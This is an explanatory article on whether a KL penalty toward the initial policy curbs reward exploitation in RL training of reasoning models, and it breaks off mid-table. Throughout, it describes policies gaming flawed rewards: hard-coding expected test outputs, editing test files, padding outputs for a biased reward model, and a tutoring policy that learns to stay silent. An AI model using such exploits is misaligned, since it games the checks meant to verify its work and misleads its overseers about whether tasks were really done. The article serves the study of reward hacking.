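# Does a KL penalty toward the initial policy prevent reward exploitation in reasoning RL?

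## The KL penalty and the rewards it is meant to protect

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to improve the reasoning of large language models. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, then gives an answer, which receives the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run that raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

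The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. It is usually an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, which is what the designers want, such as a correct and soundly reasoned answer. Reward exploitation, which many papers call reward hacking, means using errors in the proxy reward to raise it without raising the true reward. The KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its initial version, is a long-standing safeguard against this. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

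### One training step

In RL terms, the language model is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The initial policy is the model before this stage of RL.

In each training step for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the model with the AIME scores above, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. Early in the run, a response could be up to 32,768 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A program scores every response. The learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then calculates each response's "advantage" by subtracting the average score of the 16 responses to that question from the response's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of those 16 scores.

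Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 responses score the same, every advantage is 0 and the group's rewards don't change the model. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 such steps.

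When the score covers only the final answer, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is reinforced as much as sound reasoning. DeepSeek placed no constraint on the content of R1-Zero's reasoning and relied entirely on the score to guide it.

### Three kinds of reward

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards, which are computed by a fixed program. For mathematics, the program checks whether the final answer matches the stored one. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. It also makes a small check on format. A policy can exploit anything the program doesn't check. For example, code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs passes without solving the problem. DeepSeek's training data also includes 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so random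 guessing earns full reward on between an eighth and a quarter of them.

A reference-based reward compares the response with a stored answer. Exact matching is the simplest case, so this category overlaps with rule-based rewards. Other versions handle answers that exact matching cannot check. They use the probability that the model gives to the stored answer after its reasoning, or the verdict of a judge, a language model that grades responses. *DeepSeek-R1* prints a judge prompt that contains the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, with an instruction to return a verdict of correct or incorrect. DeepSeek used this judge to select examples for the model to imitate in later supervised training. If a judge like this supplied the reward in RL, a response could exploit it by listing several candidate answers, one of which might match.

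A learned reward is a score from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences or grades. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes reward models as proxies for the true objective, and they pick up biases from their training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that its reward model was biased towards long summaries. A policy can exploit such a bias by padding its summaries. To test the reward model, the researchers had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

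DeepSeek saw a related failure with its own helpfulness reward model, where the reward kept rising while the policy got worse on Codeforces, a programming contest site. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them easy to exploit in large-scale training. In R1's last RL stage, it used preference-based rewards for general requests, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

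### KL divergence and the penalised objective

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here the two distributions are the policy in training and a reference policy, which is the model that the penalty measures distance from. The reference policy is usually the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the log ratio between their probability under the trained policy and under the reference policy:

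KL(policy ‖ reference policy) = Σ policy(y) · ln[ policy(y) / reference policy(y) ]

The sum is over all possible responses y to a prompt, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so this example uses a policy with only three. Suppose response A reasons soundly to the right answer, B is wrong, and C reasons badly but the checker accepts it.

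| Response | Initial policy | Trained policy | Log ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound and correct | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.511 | −0.153 |
| B: wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.386 | −0.139 |
| C: unsound but accepted | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.792 | 1.075 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.783 |

The trained policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is 0.78 nats. The checker gives A and C a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so the average proxy reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.90. Only A should be rewarded, so the average true reward has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30.

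The penalty changes what training maximises. In the standard form, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives together with the warning that a policy may exploit the errors of its reward model, the objective is

E[R] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where E[R] is the average proxy reward and β is a weight that the developers choose. In the example, moving from the initial policy to the trained one gains 0.30 in reward and costs 0.78β. The move pays only if β is below about 0.38. Now compare a policy that gives A with probability 0.80 and B and C with 0.10 each. It earns the same proxy reward of 0.90 but lies only 0.24 nats from the start, so at any positive β it beats the exploiting policy. That advantage comes entirely from how rare C was in the initial policy. The objective also has an exact solution, which depends on the initial policy's probabilities throughout.

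The direction of the divergence matters too. The average is over the trained policy's responses, so a response that the initial policy almost never gave adds a lot to the divergence once the trained policy gives it often, while one that the trained policy no longer gives adds nothing. Swapping the two policies in the example gives 0.63 nats instead of 0.78, so KL is not strictly a distance, although people in the field often call it one.

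For real responses, the log ratio is a sum with one term per token, and the training code computes these terms by running both models on the same text. How the code estimates the KL divergence from them also matters. Long responses have many terms, so the totals can be much larger than in the toy example, and values of β that work in practice are correspondingly small.

### Why stay near the start

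The KL penalty is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks on melodies and on text codes for molecules, then used RL to improve their output. The rewards were hand-written, such as rules of music theory, and they wrote that such rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". So Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalised the KL divergence from it. This let the rewards correct particular faults while the network kept most of what it had learned from data.

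Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and gave the rationale that later work repeats. They first trained their reward model only on text from the initial policy. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, and the reward model learned to predict their choices, so its scores are most reliable for similar text. As RL changes the policy's output, the reward model has to extrapolate, and training rewards the policy for responses that the model mistakenly scores too high. Subtracting β times the log ratio from each response's reward keeps the policy close to the initial one, where the scores are more reliable. To address the same problem, the researchers also kept collecting human labels on the policy's new output and retrained the reward model on them.

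Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. Its output turned into strings of cheerful fragments such as "easily easily easily!". They trained another policy on human preferences for positive text, with the penalty and with β adjusted automatically to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats. Human judges preferred its output to the untuned model's in 88% of comparisons.

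Two other episodes in the paper show that fluent text close to the initial policy can still be far from what the designers want. In the first, summarisation policies learned mostly to copy, and 98% of the sentences in their summaries of news articles were copied whole. The labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the error was in the labels, and a penalty that keeps the policy where the reward model predicts the labels well would not correct it. In the second, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the policy was still pulled toward natural language. The labelers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, whatever the prompt.

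Stiennon and colleagues provide the clearest early evidence for the rationale. They trained policies against one reward model with different values of β, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Policies that moved slightly away from the initial policy wrote better summaries. As policies moved further, people preferred their summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. This supports the idea that a reward model is useful only within some distance of its training data. It does not show whether the penalty keeps policies within that distance better than, say, ending training early.

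The penalty reached reasoning models through *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO. The paper describes the penalty as the standard way to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. Earlier methods subtracted it from the reward at each token, but GRPO adds it directly to the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question, set the penalty coefficient β to 0.04 and scored the responses with a learned reward. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

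A year later, R1-Zero used rule-based rewards and a β of 0.001, forty times smaller than the earlier value. The original argument for the penalty doesn't carry over to rule-based rewards, because answer checkers and unit tests aren't fitted to samples from the initial policy. They therefore have no training region outside which their scores become less reliable. They can still contain errors, which a policy may find close to where it started or far away. A weaker claim may still apply, that the initial policy rarely produces exploits and that staying close to it keeps them rare. How far that holds depends on the initial policy and the task.

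### Three jobs for one penalty

Developers use the KL penalty to protect against reward exploitation, but also to keep training stable and to preserve what the model could already do, including writing readable text. The early papers mix these purposes. Stiennon and colleagues say that the penalty stops the policy from "collapsing to a single mode" (giving nearly the same response every time) and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep text coherent, since they had told their labelers to judge only style.

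Results about one of these jobs are easy to mistake for results about another. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task and was rarely earned, with the error rate rising during training. This is evidence about stability, and the experiments had no separate reference policy; their KL term measured distance from the policy that had just generated the training samples. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that treats penalised RL as a form of Bayesian inference, also credits the penalty with preventing the policy from collapsing onto a few responses, but a policy can produce varied responses and still exploit its reward in most of them.

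Lambert cites a study in which the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, closely predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities (R² = 0.96). This is a reason to care about drift from the original model, though a model can drift without exploiting its reward. The case for the penalty is weaker for readability, since R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty and its chains of thought still mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, that reward kept the language consistent throughout training but slightly reduced coding performance.

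A developer may have good reason to keep the KL penalty for stability, or to drop it because it slows learning, but neither decision settles whether the penalty limits reward exploitation.

### Clipping limits each step, the penalty limits the total

PPO and GRPO also restrain the policy through clipping, which readers often confuse with the KL penalty. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the older algorithm from which GRPO descends. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced clipping to allow several updates from one batch of samples without abrupt changes to the policy. For a language model, clipping uses the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced the samples. Once this ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it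 further no longer improves the objective.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training averaged −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty and 0.82 with clipping. Schulman and colleagues also tried replacing clipping with a KL penalty, likewise measured from the previous policy, which reached 0.74 at best. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) also describes clipping as making training more stable by limiting the change between successive policies.

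The clipping limit resets with every new batch of samples, so small permitted changes compound. If a token starts training with a probability of 0.1% and that probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each round of sampling and updating, it reaches about 24% after thirty rounds without exceeding the clipping range in any of them. Clipping does not prevent this slow growth, even if the token begins an exploit. A KL penalty toward the initial policy does penalize it, because the log ratio for that token has risen from 0 to about 5.5.

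GRPO's objective includes both clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping compares the current policy with the one that generated the samples, while the penalty compares it with a reference policy. DeepSeek set both loosely. In the first RL stage for R1, a token's probability could grow up to elevenfold before clipping took effect. DeepSeek also reset the reference policy to the current policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the policy can move far from where it began over thousands of steps, and that the resets balance exploration against stability. After the first reset, the objective no longer measured distance from the initial policy.

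## What the penalised policy inherits from the initial policy

If the reference policy stays fixed at the initial policy and training fully maximises the penalised objective, the resulting policy has an exact formula. The formula shows how much the penalty protects against exploits in this ideal case. Real training usually ends at a different policy, sometimes with fewer exploits than the formula predicts and sometimes with many more.

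### The optimum in closed form

Take a single prompt x. Write π(y|x) for the trained policy's probability of response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the initial policy's. The aim is to choose probabilities that sum to 1 and maximise

Σ π(y|x) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero gives

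R(y) − β · ( ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives ln π(y|x) = ln π_ref(y|x) + R(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides gives the optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is strictly concave whenever β is positive, so it has no other maximum. The formula multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor that depends only on its reward.

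Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The initial policy is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimum is the posterior. The smaller β is, the stronger the evidence. They also show that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the trained policy to π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact relation. The objective equals β · [ ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*) ], so any increase in the objective reduces the divergence from π*.

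Korbak and colleagues see preserving variety as the main benefit of the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which they note would happen even with a perfect reward. The Bayesian reading offers no similar remedy for a faulty reward. If a checker accepts a wrong answer, that counts as evidence for the answer, and the posterior moves toward it.

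### Exploits keep their share of accepted answers

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

If a and b earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the odds of a against b are the same as in the initial policy for every positive β.

Suppose the initial policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and gives an answer that the checker rejects 60% of the time. Accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of each accepted answer by exp(2), about 7.39. The three weights become 2.22, 0.74 and 0.60, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 62%, 21% and 17%.

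| β | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | Exploits among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 36% | 12% | 52% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Approaching 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

At β = 0.5, the exploit still makes up a quarter of accepted answers, but it appears twice as often as under the initial policy. The correct answer also appears twice as often, so a developer who measures only accuracy sees an improvement. A stronger penalty reduces the rates of both the exploit and the correct answer by the same factor. Limiting the exploit to 12% of all answers requires a β of about 3, which leaves accuracy at 36%.

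The last row is the initial policy with every rejected answer removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Of all the policies that the checker always accepts, it has the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy. For a pass/fail reward, exploits' share of the optimal penalised policy's answers never exceeds their share in the filtered model, which is their initial share of accepted answers. Training without a penalty has no such guarantee, because a policy that gives only the exploit scores the same as one that gives only correct answers.

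The guarantee applies to each problem separately, so it is weakest on hard problems. If the initial policy solves a problem 1% of the time and exploits the checker 5% of the time, the optimal policy for small β exploits the checker 83% of the time. Averaging over easy and hard problems can hide this high exploit rate.

### How rare an exploit has to be

By the same formula, if the policy never answers a question correctly and an exploit has initial probability p, the odds of the exploit against a rejected answer at the optimum are p · exp(1/β) to 1 − p. The exploit therefore stays rare only if p is well below exp(−1/β), and it makes up most responses once p exceeds roughly that value.

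That threshold is about 12% with β = 0.5, about one in 72 billion with the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, and too small to matter with R1-Zero's 0.001. These figures assume that the reward is 0 or 1 and that the objective is applied as written, but training code can apply β in ways that change its effective strength.

At such settings, the main protection against a very rare exploit is that training never samples it. R1-Zero sampled about 5.3 million responses (10,400 steps of 512). A response with a probability of one in 72 billion would almost certainly not appear among them unless training on other responses had first made it more likely. This protection would exist without a penalty, and it disappears if the policy finds the exploit in stages, each common enough to be sampled and rewarded.

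### When the exploit scores higher

The equal-odds result holds only when the exploit and the honest answer earn exactly the same reward. If the exploit scores 1.0 and the honest answer 0.8, perhaps because a judge scores confident answers higher or a learned reward scores long ones higher, the odds shift toward the exploit by a factor of exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.5 that factor is 1.49, and exploits rise from 25% to 33% of honest and exploiting answers combined. With β = 0.05 it is about 55 and exploits make up 95%, a share that approaches 100% as β approaches 0.

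Pass/fail checkers produce exact ties, but learned rewards, graded judges and sums of several rewards rarely do. For these, the protection depends on the size of the reward's error relative to β. If the error has no upper limit, there is also no limit on the factor by which the penalised policy can raise the odds of an exploit relative to a correct solution.

By the same arithmetic, if a better checker gives the exploit 0.8 and the honest answer 1.0, then at β = 0.05 the exploit's share of their combined probability falls from 25% to about 0.6%. No choice of β could reduce that share while the scores were tied, so small errors in the reward can matter far more than the penalty's strength.

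### Why training leaves the optimum

The formula assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one, but neither assumption holds for a neural network.

Dymetman examines what happens when the network cannot represent the optimum exactly. His toy example has five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy gives valid outputs 93% of the time, in the same proportions as the initial policy. Another gives them 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. For small enough β, the second scores higher on the objective, because the extra 5 points of reward outweigh the larger KL penalty. The argument applies whether that single output is an honest solution or an exploit, so a policy that concentrates this way could settle on an exploit.

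Ordinary gradient training also changes the odds between tied responses. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, derive the effect for a policy with separate parameters for every response. Without a KL penalty, the log odds between two accepted responses change at a rate proportional to the difference in their probabilities, multiplied by the fraction of responses that the checker still rejects, so the more common response gains probability relative to the other. This helps when the correct answer starts out more likely, as in the 30% and 10% example, and does harm on hard questions where the exploit starts out more likely.

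Even so, some training runs without a penalty keep roughly the initial share of exploits. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python tasks, using GRPO with β = 0. The reward came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and Zhang used a much larger set of extra tests to find rewarded programs that might be wrong. In the main model, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is within the noise. The share was also flat in another model and fell in the third. An audit of the main model's 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the other failures were artefacts of the extra tests.

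Zhang then sampled the untrained models on 11 recurring errors. For nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among accepted wrong programs before training as after. The runs lasted only 400 steps and the models were small, but the runs used no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why the share of exploits stayed stable.

### An experiment with multiplication

Other studies have found that training amplifies exploits. To explain the disagreement, Li and colleagues used a task small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. The task had 64 prompts, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and 100 possible answers, from "00" to "99".

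For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from each prompt having its own to all 64 sharing one. The checker's error rate was the same throughout. Before RL, the model was correct 44% of the time, and exploits made up about 13% of accepted answers on the average prompt.

At the penalised optimum, the number of prompts that share a wrong answer makes no difference, because the formula treats each prompt separately. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update for one prompt changes the answers to others. Suppose the checker currently accepts a fraction V of the policy's answers. An accepted answer then has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one an advantage of −V. If a wrong answer is equally likely on every prompt and a fraction u of the prompts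 accept it, the average push on it is

u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

Shared parameters therefore tend to make the wrong answer more common when u is above V and less common when u is below V. V rises as training succeeds, so a wrong answer may become more common early in training and less common later. In the full theory, u is a weighted fraction that depends on how often the model gives the wrong answer on each prompt and how strongly the prompts' gradients overlap. Li and colleagues present this effect as one part of the change, and other effects in their model were about as large.

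They trained without a KL penalty and measured how far the exploits' share of accepted answers moved from its starting value of about 0.13:

| Training method | Each prompt has its own wrong answer | One wrong answer passes everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with groups of 8 | −0.103 | +0.663 |
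| Plain gradient descent | −0.077 | +0.867 |

Training almost eliminated wrong answers that worked on only one prompt, but a wrong answer that worked on every prompt often became dominant. Under plain gradient descent, it replaced the correct answers entirely. The +0.028 is an average over ten runs that varied widely. At still higher learning rates, even the wrong answers specific to one prompt became more common.

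Li and colleagues tested whether sharing the network across prompts was the cause by giving each prompt its own copy. This removed the dependence on how many prompts accepted the wrong answer. When every prompt accepted the same wrong answer, the separate copies reduced exploits by 0.09 and reached 96% accuracy.

### What the penalty did in that experiment

Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty toward the initial policy. In the condition where each prompt had its own wrong answer, training had reduced the exploits' share by 0.104. Raising β to 0.3 eliminated that reduction, leaving the share at its initial value (a change of 0.000), and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

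The equal-odds result explains most of that loss. If exploits stay at about 13% of accepted answers on the average prompt, accuracy cannot exceed about 87%, even when the checker accepts everything the policy writes. The remaining loss, about 5 points, comes from rejected answers, which a β of 0.3 does not eliminate.

Here the penalty clearly made exploitation worse, but this does not show that it usually does. Li and colleagues tested it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, where even the wrong answer that passed everywhere gained little on average, so there was little amplification for the penalty to prevent. In the GRPO condition, where exploits rose by 0.663, the formula implies that a strong enough penalty would pull them back toward 13%. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the initial policy's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise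 reach.

A developer seldom knows whether an exploit will work on one problem or many. An exploit that works on one badly tested problem resembles the wrong answers specific to a single prompt, while a trick such as editing the test file could work on every problem. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why Zhang found no growth and others did, but they have not tested this on those models. They also planted their own exploits, which were two-digit strings, in the model's earlier training, whereas a real policy may have to discover more complicated exploits itself.

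### Staying close to an imitation of people

So far we have assumed that the initial policy exploits the reward at some known rate. The penalty is often used in the broader hope that a policy close to a language model will not do things people would not do, because the model imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this inference fails.

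The argument involves three policies: the people whom developers trust, the model that imitates them, and the policy that RL produces. Training the imitator keeps the KL divergence from the people to the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the RL policy to the imitator small. If KL divergence satisfied the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do, the RL policy would then have to be close to the people too. It does not, so the RL policy can still be far from them.

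Suppose people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the RL policy takes it 5% of the time. The divergence from people to the imitator is 0.01 nats, and the divergence from the RL policy to the imitator is 0.04 nats. The divergence from the RL policy to people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator is uncertain what people would do, so it has to give some probability to actions they would in fact refuse. An optimiser can find the action with the highest reward among these and make it common.

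Cohen and colleagues prove a strong version of this for an idealised imitator. The imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe the demonstrator's behaviour, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. It predicts with the weighted mixture and updates the weights as data arrives. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, formalises a preference for simple explanations.

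They prove that once something happens for the first time, some policy can earn a reward arbitrarily close to the maximum while its total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime stays below a fixed bound. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the new event, the reward function and the target level of reward, plus a small constant. It does not depend on how safely the demonstrator behaved.

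The proof shows that the imitator already gives some weight to the dangerous policy. Any program that describes the demonstrator has a variant that behaves identently until the new event and maximises reward afterwards. If the variant needs 20 extra bits, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's. Earlier data cannot lower that ratio, because both programs made the same predictions about it. Since this holds for every such program, at least about a millionth of the imitator's total weight is on programs predicting that the demonstrator will now start maximising reward. A policy that starts maximising reward at the new event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it continues.

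More training data helps only by covering more of the simple events, so that the simplest event not yet seen takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy could also copy the imitator, with no KL penalty, until a suitable event occurs.

Several of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the agent acts in a single endless episode. The theorem also proves only that a high-reward policy exists, not that training would find it. The danger depends on nearly maximal reward meaning bad behaviour, which would not hold if the reward came from a checker that accepts only correct proofs. The general mechanism may still carry over to real models: starting a simple, strange behaviour adds a limited number of nats to the KL divergence, and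 continuing it adds almost none.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for that mechanism in Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

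The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a good setting. Once the policy found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never began to learn. They switched to a hard limit on the total KL divergence over an episode, of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. They kept three trained policies for each limit and discarded one 10-nat run that had learned much less than the rest.

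With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and keeping exchanges short left room for more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added little more. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently.

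GPT-3.5-turbo judged pairs of transcripts. It rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%. It rated the 10-nat policy's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 82%. The tighter KL limit therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from the people who wrote the training data than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. They are judging by plausibility, since nobody counted such conversations.

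Episode length matters especially for reasoning models. When the researchers doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL limits the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same under the 10-nat limit and rose under the 20-nat limit, although the average divergence per token had halved. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total KL divergence. Early in training, R1-Zero could write responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Over a response of that length, 20 nats is about 0.0006 nats per token, which would look negligible on a chart of per-token averages.

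The experiment did not involve a reasoning task, and its reward had an obvious flaw. It also left part of the theory untested. The theorem relies on reward maximisation itself having a short description, whereas silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, which measures the difference between probabilities instead of their ratio, would be worse than limiting KL divergence, and they do not propose giving up KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference policy is the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that an action with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability.

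One proposal is to change the reference policy so that it gives zero probability to more of the actions it should rule out. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

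Suppose one plausible model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator gives A 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0, and asks for help 10% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian average would have given C a nonzero probability, which an optimiser could have increased.

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The KL divergence from any policy to the imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from that policy to the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. This holds even though KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. With a suitable threshold for plausibility, the demonstrator stays among the plausible models with high probability. Requests for help also become rare, because the sum over time of the cube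 of their probability is finite.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues mention that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

The approach also limits what the policy can achieve. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. The commenter argued that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have tried the steps that led to it. Another replied that predictions of reward also become unreliable in new situations, so imitation may be at least as good a guide. Cohen and colleagues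 accept that staying close to human behaviour could cap performance, and claim only a route to results that are somewhat better than human and not catastrophic. This limit matters for reasoning RL because an unfamiliar line of argument may be either an exploit or the discovery the developers were hoping for.

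## When reward errors are heavy-tailed

If a reward's error has no upper limit, a penalised policy can raise an exploit's odds by any factor. Whether it can do so while keeping the KL divergence from the initial policy small depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and ask what a KL penalty guarantees about V. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

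### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > t), the probability that a value exceeds t, falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Formally, this means e^(at) · P(X > t) grows without limit for every positive a. All other distributions are light-tailed.

Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Heavy-tailed distributions include power laws, such as P(X > t) = t⁻³, and the lognormal, which describes a variable whose logarithm is normally distributed. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a normal distribution and 10,000 from a power law in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025). The normal samples spanned a range of less than 10, while the power-law samples included values around 400.

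### A large gain for almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues first prove a theorem about any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However high a mean you ask for, and however small a KL divergence you allow, there is another distribution that meets both demands. The proof constructs it:

1. Choose c, the amount by which the mean should rise, and a threshold t much larger than c.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all values above t by one common factor, so that they add up to c/t.
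3. Multiply the probabilities of all other values by another common factor, so that the total is 1 again.
4. Increase t until the KL divergence is small enough.

Steps 2 and 3 move a probability of about c/t to values that all exceed t, so the mean rises by at least about c. Let q be the original probability of exceeding t, and let p = c/t be the new one. The KL divergence from the original distribution is

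p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − q) ]

The second term vanishes as t grows, because p and q both approach 0. The first term is at most (c/t) · ln(1/q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this term vanishes too, while the gain in the mean remains.

Take the power law P(X > t) = t⁻³ for t of at least 1. Its mean is 1.5, and the values above any threshold t average 1.5t. Moving a probability of 10/t beyond t gives these results:

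| Threshold t | Original probability of exceeding t | New probability | Rise in the mean | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
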